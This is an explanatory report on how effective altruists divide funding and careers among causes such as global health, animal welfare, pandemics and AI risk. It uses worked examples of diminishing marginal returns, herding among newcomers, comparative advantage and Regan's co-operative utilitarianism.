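# Herding, contrarian choices and the division of labour in how effective altruists allocate themselves among causes

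## Causes, margins and who decides

Effective altruism is a research field and a social movement whose members look for the ways of helping others that do the most good for a given amount of money or effort, and act on what they find. Scholars at Oxford University first formalised the idea. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply it. In *Effective Altruism*, William MacAskill describes it as a project rather than a set of moral commitments. Members share the aim of benefiting others as much as possible and the method of using evidence and careful reasoning, but they disagree about much else.

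Most donors and volunteers begin with a problem that has already affected them, but effective altruists treat the choice of problem as an open question. They use "cause" to mean a broad problem that money or careers can go to.

Global health draws the most money. Over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in rich countries typically spend more than $1 million to save a life. Advocates for farm animals point out that nearly 10 billion land animals pass through American factory farms each year, about 1,400 for every animal in a pet shelter. Yet shelters receive around $5 billion a year, and advocacy against factory farming receives $97 million. People who work on pandemics point out that the United States spends $8 billion a year on preventing them and some $280 billion a year on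 counterterrorism, although COVID-19 alone killed more than 21 million people and terrorism killed about 500,000 in fifty years. The fourth large cause is AI risk, which includes the danger that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. A few thousand researchers work on AI alignment, the problem of getting such systems to further human values, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making the systems more powerful. Climate change and nuclear risk also have advocates.

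All these figures come from the movement's introduction, which aims to win over newcomers, and a ratio of spending to victims leaves out whether anyone knows how to help. But they do show how the movement argues. Members act on this reasoning mainly by giving money or by using it to choose their jobs. More than 11,000 people have pledged 10% of their income, according to *Find the best ways to help others*, the movement's home page.

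### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

*How to choose which world problem to focus on*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out the standard three-part test for comparing causes. Scale is how many individuals a problem affects, how badly and for how long. Neglectedness is how few people and resources already go to it. Tractability, or solvability, is how much progress extra work would make, which 80,000 Hours later measured as the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. A doubling might remove 10% or more of the damage where progress is easy, and 1% where it is slow.

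Scale is the good done per percentage point of the problem solved, tractability is the number of percentage points solved by doubling the resources, and neglectedness is how far one more person or dollar goes towards that doubling. When the three are multiplied, the intermediate units cancel, leaving the good done by the next unit of money or labour, which economists call the marginal return. An extra $1 million doubles the budget of a cause that has $1 million but adds only 0.01% to the budget of one that has $10 billion.

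Neglectedness matters because returns usually diminish. The charity Malaria Consortium sends medicine first to the regions where malaria is most common and treatment scarcest. When it raises more money, it expands to regions with less malaria, where the same amount saves fewer lives. The cost of saving a life has also risen over time. In the 2000s, expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, and others have since taken most of those opportunities. Providing antimalarial medicine, among the cheapest ways to save lives today, costs around $3,000 per life saved.

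How fast returns diminish is less certain. 80,000 Hours assumes a logarithmic curve, in which every doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress. It says this shape is the most plausible and most widely used, but hard to establish. Which resources to count also depends on the problem. Malaria nets last about two years, so the relevant sum is what donors spend in those two years, but a malaria vaccine needs to be invented only once, so for that it is everything ever spent on the research.

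### Equal margins

Suppose two causes are equally large and equally tractable. The world spends $10 billion a year on one and $1 billion on the other, and in either cause each doubling of the yearly budget does 100 units of good. The next billion doubles the smaller budget, so it does 100 units there. In the larger cause it adds a tenth to the budget and does about 14. If donors go on adding to the smaller cause, its advantage shrinks:

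| Yearly budget of the smaller cause | Good done by the next $1 billion there | Good done by the next $1 billion in the larger cause |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100 | 14 |
| $2 billion | 58 | 14 |
| $4 billion | 32 | 14 |
| $7 billion | 19 | 14 |
| $10 billion | 14 | 14 |

Past $10 billion the advantage reverses, and the advice to enter the smaller cause, which was right at the top of the table, becomes wrong even though the problem itself hasn't changed.

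If the next dollar would do more good in one cause than the last dollar does in another, moving a dollar from the second cause to the first raises the total. The best allocation therefore has the same marginal return in every cause that receives money. In this example, that means splitting the $11 billion evenly. Compared with a world in which each cause has $1 billion, the ten-to-one split adds 332 units of good and the even split adds 492.

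An even split is right only because the two causes are equal in size and tractability. If a doubling did three times as much good in the larger cause, the best split would be $8.25 billion to $2.75 billion, in proportion to what a doubling achieves in each. The smaller cause would still be underfunded, so a small gift there would do a little over three times as much good as in the larger one. If a doubling did ten times as much good in the larger cause, the existing split would already be ideal, and the smaller cause's neglect would be no reason to enter it.

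The argument also assumes diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that returns can increase inside a single organisation, or in a field with fewer than about 100 people working on it. In those cases, spreading resources evenly may leave every project too small to achieve much, and it is better to pick one and build it up.

### A few funders and a great many donors

GiveWell, which researches global health programmes and directs donors' money to them, applies the rule of equal margins through a threshold. It sets the minimum cost-effectiveness at a level where it expects to be able to fully fund every opportunity above it. GiveWell reports in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that it lowered the threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times because it expected more money. It estimates that this may lead to around $90 million of grants in 2026 that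 it might not otherwise have made. Most of what it funds is well above the threshold, but the change shows diminishing returns, since a larger budget leads GiveWell to fund somewhat less cost-effective opportunities.

Few organisations are in a position to do this. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore 2026), written for Giving What We Can, the organisation behind the 10% pledge, estimates that the movement sent about $2 billion to high-impact charities in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion in 2024. It attributes roughly 80% of this to GiveWell and Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its rounded figures, about $1 billion for Coefficient Giving and $490 million for GiveWell, give a share closer to 75%, and the total leaves out several organisations that did not report, so the true share is probably a little lower. About half the money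 went to global health and about 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks, including those from AI and pandemics.

The funding behind the two organisations is even more concentrated. Coefficient Giving's largest partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. On those figures, one couple's foundation supplied roughly two-fifths of all the money in Moore's count. Coefficient Giving has also committed $1 billion to GiveWell's grants, so GiveWell depends partly on the same source. Moore counts roughly 86,000 donors giving through the movement's organisations, which he treats as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and a small share of them account for most of the giving.

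Concentration makes some corrections easy. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, writes that the organisation has tried to equalise marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas" by moving money to the higher-return area. It can also move quickly. It raised its funding for technical AI safety research from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

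Berger says that Coefficient Giving still faces zero-sum budget decisions between worldviews, which are sets of moral and empirical assumptions that favour different causes. He also says that many of its best grants were not among existing opportunities, because staff first had to recruit a founder or in effect create the organisation that would receive the money. If a funder this large misjudges a cause, few others have the money to make up the difference. That may change, as Moore expects a "third wave" of donors, among them people growing rich from AI companies. But he is unsure whether and when the money will arrive, and many of these donors may give through the same two organisations.

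### Careers and replaceability

Nobody holds a comparable position over careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and online forum, counted about 58,000 people who at least explored the ideas through its programmes in 2025. Of these, about 10,000 were actively engaged and 4,900 had begun to act on the ideas substantially. By a separate measure, around 2,700 people who had recently come through its programmes were making significant contributions, mostly in jobs that CEA regards as high-impact. The counts miss people who don't take part in CEA's programmes, and CEA warns that its model will often be wrong about individuals. They still give a rough size for the group, which is several thousand people, each choosing a job for themselves.

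Funders do influence them. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A funder can create ways into a cause and pay people to take them, but it cannot reassign a researcher as it reassigns a grant, and it competes with other employers. Berger notes that some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies, and think that work is about as valuable as the job they are being offered.

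Someone considering a job also has to ask what would happen if they turned it down. Replaceability is the extent to which a job's results would be the same if the next most likely candidate held it. 80,000 Hours used to explain it with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had not taken the post, someone else probably would have, so their own contribution is smaller than 100 lives. Taken at face value, the argument can make almost any competitive job look pointless, and the organisation later gave it less weight. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) argues that when someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often finds no suitable substitute and leaves the post empty.

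A second difficulty arises when the candidates all belong to one community. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* describes the organisation's own search for a researcher. Several candidates worried that they were replaceable and did not join. Rob Wiblin took the job and was probably better at it than they would have been, so by the surgeon's calculation they were right to stand aside. But Wiblin had been running the Centre for Effective Altruism. A colleague spent half his time filling that gap, which took him away from the Global Priorities Project, and the project then had to look for a new director. If one of the other candidates had accepted, both of these disruptive transitions would have been avoided. A candidate's calculation should also include the value of what the person they displace does instead.

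### AI timelines

Members also disagree about the numbers that go into these calculations, most of all about AI. An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI will transform the world. Timelines are "short" when most of the probability falls within about a decade. They affect estimates of marginal returns because a training scheme that takes fifteen years to produce results is worth little to someone who expects the transformation in five years and a great deal to someone who expects it in forty.

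According to the movement's introduction, various arguments and expert surveys suggest that human-level AI is more likely than not this century, and many forecasters expect it within ten years. Berger, who spent most of his time at Coefficient Giving on global health and wellbeing, writes that people with short timelines predicted recent progress much more accurately than he did, and that fast progress now seems to him the default. He adds that extrapolating a trend in this way can also drive a bubble. For now, his organisation spreads its AI grants over projects that seem useful in many different futures, while paying more attention to the possibility of short timelines.

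### One choice among many

80,000 Hours ranks problems by what "an additional person" can achieve, given how society already allocates its effort. This is sound advice for one reader, but thousands of people read it and may all move to the same cause. If twenty donors with $1 billion each act on the top row of the table, each assuming that the others will stay where they are, they will all give to the smaller cause. It will then have $21 billion to the larger cause's $10 billion, and the last billion given will do 7 units of good, when it would have done 14 in the larger cause. A large funder may notice and shift its own grants to compensate, but people choosing careers have to guess what the others will do, often while the others are guessing about them. One method is to take everyone else's choices as fixed and pick the best option left. Another, called the portfolio approach, is to work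 out the best allocation for the whole community and move towards it. The two methods can send the same person to different jobs.

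## Choosing at the margin or by the whole allocation

In 2016 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave the name "single player approach" to reasoning that holds everyone else's choices fixed. Someone who reasons this way compares the world if they act with the world if they don't, and chooses the action that makes the largest difference.

Choosing at the margin is often right. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* (2018) gives the example of a field in which all the other donors give out of emotional attachment. A newcomer's donations won't change where the others give, so the newcomer can predict what they will fund and support the best project they leave out. The assumption that other people's choices are fixed fails in a community whose members share aims and adjust their plans to what the others do. It also fails when many people make the same calculation at once.

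The alternative is the portfolio approach, a name that Todd credits to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. Here a person looks at the community as if it were a single agent trying to do as much good as it can, although the choice at the end is still one person's. There are three steps:

1. List the best opportunities open to the whole community, meaning everything above a "community bar" for being worth a member's time.
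2. Work out which allocation of people to those opportunities would do the most good.
3. Choose the action that best moves the community towards that allocation over the coming years.

Cotton-Barratt (2017) applied the idea to AI, arguing that the community should invest in strategies for several AI scenarios. Under this approach, someone choosing a career asks which good opportunity the other members are most neglecting, rather than which opportunity is best in general.

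How much this matters depends on how responsive other people are. Todd describes two extremes. In a single-player world, everyone else's choices are fixed, and a person can only take the best opportunity left over. In a fully responsive community, everyone would swap to any job above the bar if that improved the whole allocation. Real communities lie in between, and 80,000 Hours accepts that many worthwhile swaps never happen.

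### Twenty newcomers

Suppose that 58 people work on cause A and 42 on cause B, and that the total value of their work is 60 ln(a) + 40 ln(b), where a and b are the numbers of people in each cause and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the people in A always adds about 42 units of value, and doubling the people in B adds about 28. One more person adds roughly 60/a units in A or 40/b in B, so the next person would add about 1.03 units in A or 0.95 in B.

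Twenty newcomers now choose at the same time. Each sees that the return is higher in A, assumes that nobody else is about to move, and enters A. Although no newcomer copied another or misread the figures, A ends up with 78 people and a marginal return of 0.77, while the marginal return in B is still 0.95.

The best allocation equalises the two marginal returns, which happens when 60% of the 120 people work on A. If 14 newcomers join A and 6 join B, the totals are 72 and 48, and the next person would add 0.83 in either cause.

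Sending everyone to A adds 17.8 units of good, compared with 18.3 for the best split. The loss is only 0.54 units, or 3%, even though six of the twenty people are in the wrong cause. The twenty achieve about as much as 19 well-placed people would. The loss is small because a misplaced person still does nearly as much good as they would in the other cause, and the difference is close to zero near the best split. Misplacing one newcomer loses about 0.01 units, misplacing three loses 0.13 and misplacing six loses 0.54, so the loss grows roughly with the square of the number misplaced.

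It becomes large when there are many newcomers compared with the people already there:

| Newcomers | Best split between A and B | Good added by the best split | Good added if all enter A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 and 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | none |
| 20 | 14 and 6 | 18.3 | 17.8 | 3% |
| 50 | 32 and 18 | 40.6 | 37.3 | 8% |
| 100 | 62 and 38 | 69.4 | 60.1 | 13% |

Five newcomers are right to go to A together, but if a hundred do so, the next person would add 0.38 units in A and 0.95 in B. On a logarithmic curve only proportions matter, so twenty people joining a community of twenty would lose as large a share as a hundred joining a hundred. The danger is therefore greatest in young causes, which a single year's intake can double. It is also greater where returns fall faster than on a logarithmic curve, for example because a field has few posts to fill.

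### Which margin

The newcomers went wrong because they used the marginal return from before anyone moved. If one of them instead forecasts that 14 of the other nineteen will enter A and 5 will enter B, the return is 0.83 in A and 0.85 in B, so they should enter B. If the forecast is 13 and 6, the returns are reversed and they should enter A. Once the newcomers have settled at 14 and 6, nobody can do more good by moving. Someone who reasons at the margin and predicts the others correctly therefore reaches the same answer as someone who begins with the whole allocation. 80,000 Hours similarly says that thinking at the margin isn't wrong, but that in a community it has to include how other people will respond.

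Predicting the others' choices is the hard part, because they are making predictions too. A newcomer who expects all nineteen to enter A should go to B, where the return is 0.95 against 0.78. But if all twenty reason this way, they will all enter B and lose 2.7 units, five times as much as if they had all entered A. If each instead chose at random, with a 70% chance of A, they would lose about 0.06 units on average without having to communicate. But to find the 70% figure, they would have to work out the best split for the whole group.

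Hiring involves a different kind of response, in which other people adjust after the choice is made. Todd (2017), in *How Can We Best Work Together As a Community?*, describes what happens when a candidate, Amy, takes a job that Bob would otherwise have taken. Bob takes another job, which frees whoever would have had that one, and so on. The chain ends at a post that would have stayed empty, or at the best job that nobody would otherwise have taken. Even if Amy is completely replaceable, she has added one person at the community's margin, and she may have let several people move to jobs that suit them better. A calculation that assumes Bob's job stays the same misses these effects.

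### Careers and comparative advantage

The twenty newcomers were interchangeable, unlike real people. People have a comparative advantage in a task when, compared with the rest of the group, they are relatively better at it than at other tasks, whatever their absolute skill. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* uses two invented people to show when this matters. Carlie would do 2 units of good in research and 7 in outreach, while Dave would do 1 and 4. If both fields have room, both people should do outreach, for a total of 11, and comparative advantage is irrelevant.

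Now suppose each field has one useful post, so a second person in either adds nothing. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, they achieve 8 units of good, and if they swap they achieve 6. Dave should do research, even though he is better at outreach than at research and Carlie is better than him at both. He gives up 3 units by doing research instead of outreach, while she would give up 5. This assumes Dave is willing to respond to Carlie's choice. If he will do outreach whatever she does, she should do research, because a second person in outreach adds nothing.

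In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and a colleague called Matt were both considering whether to run the organisation or to earn a high salary and donate from it. Matt could earn more, and they judged that Todd would be better at running it. Matt took the earning role, became one of the organisation's largest early donors, and provided the first funding for several other charities. With only two people and two roles, they could compare both arrangements.

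Todd's best-known example involves a choice between causes. Greg Lewis, a doctor who had researched for 80,000 Hours how many lives doctors save, concluded that he could do more good outside clinical medicine. According to Todd, Lewis thought AI risk might be the higher priority. But he studied public health and went into biosecurity, partly because few people in the community had a medical background.

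This is a weaker case against single-player reasoning than it looks. Suppose that the average entrant would do 1.03 units of good in AI and 0.95 in biosecurity, and that a doctor is average at AI work and 10% better than average at biosecurity. He would do about 1.05 units of good in biosecurity and 1.03 in AI, so he should choose biosecurity even if nobody else changes plans. He needs the portfolio approach only if he would do more good in AI with everyone else's choices fixed, but should still leave that work to someone less useful in biosecurity. 80,000 Hours expects the two methods to agree in many cases. They give different answers when the community's skills match its needs badly, for example when it has too many philosophers and too few people who can run an office.

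*Comparative advantage in the talent market*, a post on the movement's online forum, argues that people should take jobs where they have a comparative advantage, even in causes that don't convince them. In its example, Allison cares most about farm animals but has a doctorate in machine learning, while Bettina is an economist and former animal activist who now thinks AI matters far more. Each would do more for the other's cause than for her own, so both causes gain if they swap.

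The replies to the post are more cautious. One commenter, who works on biological risks despite believing that AI is the bigger problem, finds such moves easier between neighbouring causes. People who worry about the long-term future tend to regard both AI and biological risks as very important, so a modest advantage in skill can decide which they work on. Someone who thinks AI work is hugely more valuable than animal welfare work won't switch for a better fit, and might lose motivation if they did. Another commenter doubts that comparative advantage matters much. If people share values, each should do whatever has the most impact at the margin, and in a large community one more person hardly changes that margin. The 101st operations hire, for example, adds about as much as the 100th.

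The example of the twenty newcomers supports this. When few people move at once, the value of adding one more person to a cause barely changes, so coordination helps little. It helps more in a small team, where a second chief executive would add nothing.

### Nobody has the whole map

Under the portfolio approach, people try to move the community towards its best allocation, but nobody knows what that allocation is. 80,000 Hours says that matching everyone to every role is impractical, and that the community may be so far from the ideal that individuals should choose differently than they would if everyone else were well placed. It advises people to begin with the single-player ranking of their options and adjust it as far as they have evidence about comparative advantage. A candidate can ask an employer how large a yearly donation would be worth as much to it as hiring them, and what the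 other applicants would do if they were turned down.

Planning the whole allocation can do more harm than choosing at the margin if the planner is wrong about the ideal split. Suppose a planner believes that the two causes deserve equal numbers, which is only ten percentage points out. Todd has suggested percentages for an ideal spread, and says they could easily move by ten points or more. The planner would send 2 newcomers to A and 18 to B, and lose 2.0 units compared with the best split, nearly four times the loss from everybody entering A. The single-player newcomers needed to know only the current marginal return in each cause, which they might observe from recent projects, whereas the planner needs to know the whole curve. But single-player newcomers who shared the planner's mistaken belief would all enter B and lose 2.7 units, so choosing at the margin isn't always better when beliefs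 about the curves are wrong.

The ideal allocation also changes over time. One commenter on the forum post recalls that the skills said to be in short supply had changed from web development to AI strategy research to operations. Another imagines someone who is good at operations but even better at research, and who chooses operations because the community is short of staff. Then a more capable operations manager joins the movement, and the first person is stuck in a career that no longer makes sense. To avoid this, people have to estimate their comparative advantage relative to people who haven't joined yet. 80,000 Hours expects the movement to become more like the general population as it grows, which favours skills that are rare in that population.

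### People and funders outside the plan

Many people who affect a cause don't belong to the community. Suppose ten of the twenty newcomers are outsiders who will enter A regardless. The ten members can still produce the best allocation if four of them enter A and six enter B. If sixteen are outsiders, the four members should all enter B, which gives 74 in A and 46 in B, the closest they can get to the best allocation. With nineteen outsiders, the one remaining member is back in the single-player game and does best by forecasting the others' choices and entering whichever cause will fall short of its best share.

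Outsiders also shorten the chain of replacements. If the person Amy displaces would go on to an ordinary corporate job, she can ignore what she has freed them to do. Members who disagree with her may respond no better than outsiders. According to 80,000 Hours, a community's responsiveness depends on how well news of its needs spreads, whether people act on that news, and how far they agree about what is best. Effective altruists disagree about whether AI matters more than malaria, so there is agreement within some groups but not between others.

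A large funder's response can cancel the effect of a donation on a charity's budget. Budolfson and Spears break the good done by a donation into a product of three factors: the good done per unit of extra activity at the charity, the extra activity per dollar added to its budget, and the number of dollars the donation adds to that budget. If any factor is zero, so is the product, which they call the "hidden zero problem". When a big donor responds to a $1,000 gift by giving the same charity $1,000 less, which is called funging, the charity's budget doesn't change, and the gift has in effect gone to whatever the big donor funds instead.

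Something similar can happen to people, because funders decide how many posts each cause can pay for. If one funder supported most of the jobs in both A and B and all twenty newcomers entered A, the funder could cut six posts there and open six in B. The allocation would then be ideal, and no newcomer's choice between the causes would have made any difference to it. But the funder would have to judge the curves correctly. If it aimed at the wrong split, it could undo the newcomers' better choices in the same way. 80,000 Hours, whose largest funder is Coefficient Giving, would like to see a wider range of funders.

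### Benefits that come in lumps

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that good often accumulates unevenly, contrary to what this report has assumed so far. They criticize "myopic marginalism", the practice of predicting what the next dollar will achieve from what the last one achieved. They imagine a farmer whose field contains rocks that each take two people to lift. One worker alone lifts nothing, so if the farmer predicts the next worker's output from the first one's, she will hire nobody and leave the rocks where they are.

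Suppose that newcomers to B can add something only as a team of ten, on a project worth 12 units. The 14 and 6 split now adds only 13.0 units, because the six people in B achieve nothing. Sending everyone to A adds 17.8, and the best choice, ten in each, adds 21.5. Newcomers who compare marginal returns one at a time would not choose B, because its marginal return is zero until nine others have arrived.

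The same problem arises outside farming. Côté and Steuwer discuss harmful customs that persist because families who abandon them alone are worse off, and their daughters are often less likely to marry. Once enough families have stopped, conforming has no advantage, and everyone else soon follows. Chinese footbinding lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation after a large enough minority gave it up. A charity campaigning against such a custom would look useless by its past returns until shortly before it succeeded. The usual method works much better for malaria nets, since the next net does about as much good as the last.

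Todd considered a version of this problem in 2016, using the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only rabbits alone. He doubted that it was pressing, because hunters who can talk to each other will agree to go after the stag. He thought the real danger was that nobody would notice the stag. Côté and Steuwer identify a harder case, in which everyone can see the stag but nobody knows how many hunters it takes to catch it. The portfolio approach handles such thresholds better than single-player reasoning does, because it compares whole teams, but it requires knowing how many people are needed. Campaigners rarely know this, and past cases are too few and too different for them to work it out.

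Todd's formula for large social changes multiplies the value of the change by the increase in its probability. If a custom will collapse after somewhere between 1 and 1,000 families abandon it, and every number is equally likely, then persuading the first family has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the practice. That is a respectable expected return if ending it would do enough good. If 500 families have stopped and the custom still stands, the next one has a 1 in 500 chance. Because returns rise as more families stop, a community in this position should finish one campaign before it starts another, which is the opposite of the advice for smooth causes.

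But the calculation depends on treating every number as equally likely, and Côté and Steuwer consider the mere fact that the threshold lies somewhere in the range "too bare a guide" for estimates. They still leave effective altruists room to compare charities. They rule out gifts to wealthy universities and think it reasonable to favour campaigns that are well organised, transparent and good at meeting their goals. They hold that the evidence doesn't settle the choice between a proven health charity and a promising campaign against child marriage, and that a donor may support either.

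## Whether the individual or the group should be doing the reasoning

Nobody joined the ten-person project in cause B because nobody could achieve anything there alone. Philosophers discussed a two-person version of this problem decades before effective altruism existed. Allan Gibbard described it in 1965, and Regan (1980) built a moral theory around it in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*.

Regan imagines two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button in front of them. Neither can influence the other's choice, and the value of the outcome depends on what both do:

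| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Act consequentialism is the view that an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act open to the person in the circumstances, which include what everybody else does. Suppose that neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. If Whiff had pushed, the value would have fallen from 6 to 0, so he was right not to push, and the same goes for Poof. Each did the most good he could given the other's choice, but the result was 4 units worse than if both had pushed.

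If both push, each is also acting rightly. Regan shows more generally that when a group achieves the best outcome it can, every member has done their individual best, because if one member could have improved the outcome by acting differently, so could the group. Act consequentialism is therefore compatible with the best outcome but doesn't guarantee it.

### Attempts to repair the individual principle

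It seems obvious to most people that Whiff and Poof should both push. Regan doesn't deny this, but he points out that it doesn't follow from act consequentialism, under which Whiff should push only if Poof does.

Whiff and Poof could each treat the other's choice as a coin toss, but this leads them to the best outcome only because of the numbers Regan happened to choose. Pushing is then worth 5 units on average and not pushing is worth 3, so both push. If Whiff pushing alone were worth 5 units instead of 0, the same reasoning would lead Whiff to push and Poof not to, and they would end up with 5 units instead of 10.

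Suppose instead that they can talk beforehand and agree to push. Whiff should keep the agreement if Poof keeps it and break it if Poof breaks it. So if both break it, each still acts rightly given what the other does. The agreement helps only if it changes what they expect of each other, and Regan finds nothing in act consequentialism alone to show that it would. J. L. Mackie and Peter Singer argued that even a slight effect on expectations would grow until both people had enough reason to keep their word. Regan accepts that act consequentialists should keep agreements where most people already do, a condition that most agreements between effective altruists probably meet.

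Another idea is to count impact differently, by giving everyone who takes part in a joint project an equal share of the credit. (The Shapley value is a more elaborate way of sharing it.) Regan imagines a project worth 110 units that needs 60 of 100 people, each of whom could do 1 unit of good elsewhere. If 99 have joined, the last person, Jones, would get credit for 1.1 units by joining, so he joins even though the project already has 39 more people than it needs. Now suppose the project is worth 50 units and 59 people have joined. Jones would get credit for only 0.83 units, so he stays away and the project fails because it is one person short. Equal shares don't help Whiff and Poof either, since pushing alone achieves nothing and so earns no credit.

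### Regan's remedy

Regan calls his own theory co-operative utilitarianism. It asks each person to go through five steps:

1. Be willing to take part in a joint effort to produce the best consequences.
2. Work out who else is willing, understands the situation and can recognise the other willing people.
3. Find out what everybody else is doing, or how they would respond.
4. Identify the best plan for the willing group, given what the others do.
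5. Do one's own part in that plan.

The last two steps resemble the portfolio approach, but Regan first settles who belongs to the group. If Whiff and Poof are both willing to co-operate and recognise this in each other, their best plan is for both to push. If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff is the only member of the group, and his best plan is not to push. Regan compares him to a volunteer who can only offer to help and wait, because the lifeboat takes two people to launch. So a lone co-operator does what an act consequentialist would do, and nobody has to make a futile sacrifice.

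People who follow Regan's procedure correctly will produce the best outcome they can as a group, however many of them there are. Regan proves that no theory of the form "do the act that..." can guarantee this, so his theory specifies how to reach the decision as well as which act to choose.

The promise is weaker than it sounds, because following the procedure correctly includes identifying who is willing to cooperate. Whiff and Poof might both be willing and each wrongly believe that the other is selfish. Neither would then push, and they would get the same 6 units as before. Regan could say that they had made a mistake, whereas an act consequentialist would find no fault, but Regan has no special method for preventing it. He says that his main concern is theory, and that the rival forms of utilitarianism tend to give the same advice in practice.

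### Whether a community can have obligations

Critics of effective altruism often complain that it concentrates on charities and neglects the reform of political and economic institutions. Berkey (2018), in *The institutional critique of effective altruism*, argues that every plausible version of this complaint is consistent with the movement's core commitments. Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, summarises Berkey's argument as a dilemma. If a person's efforts would help bring about a valuable reform, effective altruists can already recommend those efforts. If the efforts would achieve nothing, because too few others will support the reform, it is unreasonable to ask for them when the same resources could meet urgent needs elsewhere.

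Dietz thinks that this overlooks cases like Regan's. He imagines two donors choosing between GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, and a group lobbying to remove restrictions on immigration. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. If both donors support the lobby, it succeeds and lifts millions out of poverty, but one gift alone achieves nothing. If both give to GiveDirectly, each has done the most good possible given the other's choice. Dietz's argument runs roughly as follows:

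1. Effective altruism asks each person to do the most good they individually can.
2. All the members of a group can succeed at this and still produce a worse outcome than they could have produced together.
3. When this happens, it seems clear that they ought to have produced the better outcome.
4. The individual principle can't explain why, because everyone has already complied with it.
5. The natural explanation is that the group itself has an obligation to do the most good it can.
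6. Effective altruism leaves this obligation out, so it is incomplete, although what it asks of individuals may be correct.

The step from 4 to 5 is the most open to dispute. Holly Lawford-Smith argues that only groups organised enough to count as agents can have obligations, since only agents can act on them. Dietz replies that the movement's organisations could plausibly meet even this standard, and that the whole community could meet a looser one, because its members share values and often work together. But a reader could accept premises 1 to 4 and instead adopt Regan's remedy, which addresses individuals.

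Berkey replies to Dietz that effective altruism is a social movement, and that this is a reason to deny that it is objectionably incomplete. This seems reasonable, since a movement can give good advice without a full theory of what groups owe. Dietz also makes this reply easier by conceding that collective obligations needn't change what any individual ought to do. If one of two donors is certain to choose GiveDirectly, Dietz agrees that the other should too.

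He sees the difficulty and suggests that effective altruists could use "team reasoning", in which a person chooses an action because it is their part in the best group plan. Team reasoners can still consider whether the others are likely to do their parts, and can refuse to join a plan when they would do more good on their own.

Dietz isn't sure that the movement has missed an opportunity of this kind. When he wrote, members of Giving What We Can had donated about $25 million, which they might have spent on the close votes of 2016 in Britain and the United States. But Hillary Clinton lost after outspending Donald Trump by about $370 million, so it is hard to say whether the money would have changed anything. Dietz is more persuasive when he warns that people who look for neglected causes may go on avoiding political campaigns, which attract a lot of attention, even when the movement is large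 enough to win one.

In *Effective altruism and systemic change*, Broi (2019) also finds Dietz's version of the critique less promising than it seems. Broi would rather question two assumptions in effective altruists' research: that marginal returns diminish and that easy opportunities remain. This objection is closer to the problem with the ten-person project in cause B.

### Collectivism and coordination

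In *Doing good together: Collectivism vs. coordination*, Hilary Greaves (2017) distinguishes two claims that people tend to confuse. Collectivists hold that on some large problems no individual makes any difference, so people will see the case for acting only if they think about what the group can do. The coordination claim is that some of the best things an individual can do involve making plans with like-minded people or persuading them to act. Greaves accepts the coordination claim and rejects collectivism.

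Her main example is a supermarket that orders 25 more chickens each time it sells 25. Customers don't know where they fall in the sequence, so each has a 24 in 25 chance of causing no deaths and a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25. That is one death on average, the same as if they had bought the chicken from a farmer who killed it for them. An individual therefore has a reason to abstain, though a collectivist might conclude otherwise because most purchases cause no extra deaths.

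Greaves accepts that the argument would fail if everyone knew exactly how many chickens the others would buy. If 579 people each knew that the other 578 were buying one, none of them could change the number of deaths alone, although together they could. She thinks political action is almost never like this. A quarter of a million people joined the 1963 March on Washington, and none of them knew how many others would come or how large a march had to be to change the law, so each had some chance of making a difference. Given what was at stake, even a small chance could justify going.

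This is a good answer to the claim that individuals never matter in mass movements, but it doesn't solve Regan's problem. Pushing has the higher expected value for Whiff only if he thinks the chance that Poof will push is above 37.5%. If each puts the other's chance at 20%, neither will push, even though neither has miscalculated. Greaves would have to rely on coordination here. Whiff could, for instance, find a way to talk to Poof, which is an individual act that could be worth up to 4 units.

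### A crowded cause and a neglected one

Suppose the twenty newcomers are choosing between the crowded cause A and the neglected cause B. If returns diminish smoothly in both, Regan's problem doesn't arise, because the newcomers are all doing their best, given what the others do, only at the ideal split of 14 and 6. Regan gives a two-person example of this kind, in which the outcome is worth 4 units if one person pushes, 3 if both do and 0 if neither does. Two act consequentialists are both doing their best there only if exactly one of them pushes.

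They lack a way to decide who goes where. Regan discusses this problem using the example of a lawn that people want to cross. They have 1,000 opportunities to do so, but the lawn can stand only about 100 crossings. He suggests that each person estimate the ideal number of crossings and how many others would gain more from crossing (or do less damage), and cross only if the second number is smaller. Nadia could likewise enter B if she thinks fewer than six of the others suit it better than she does.

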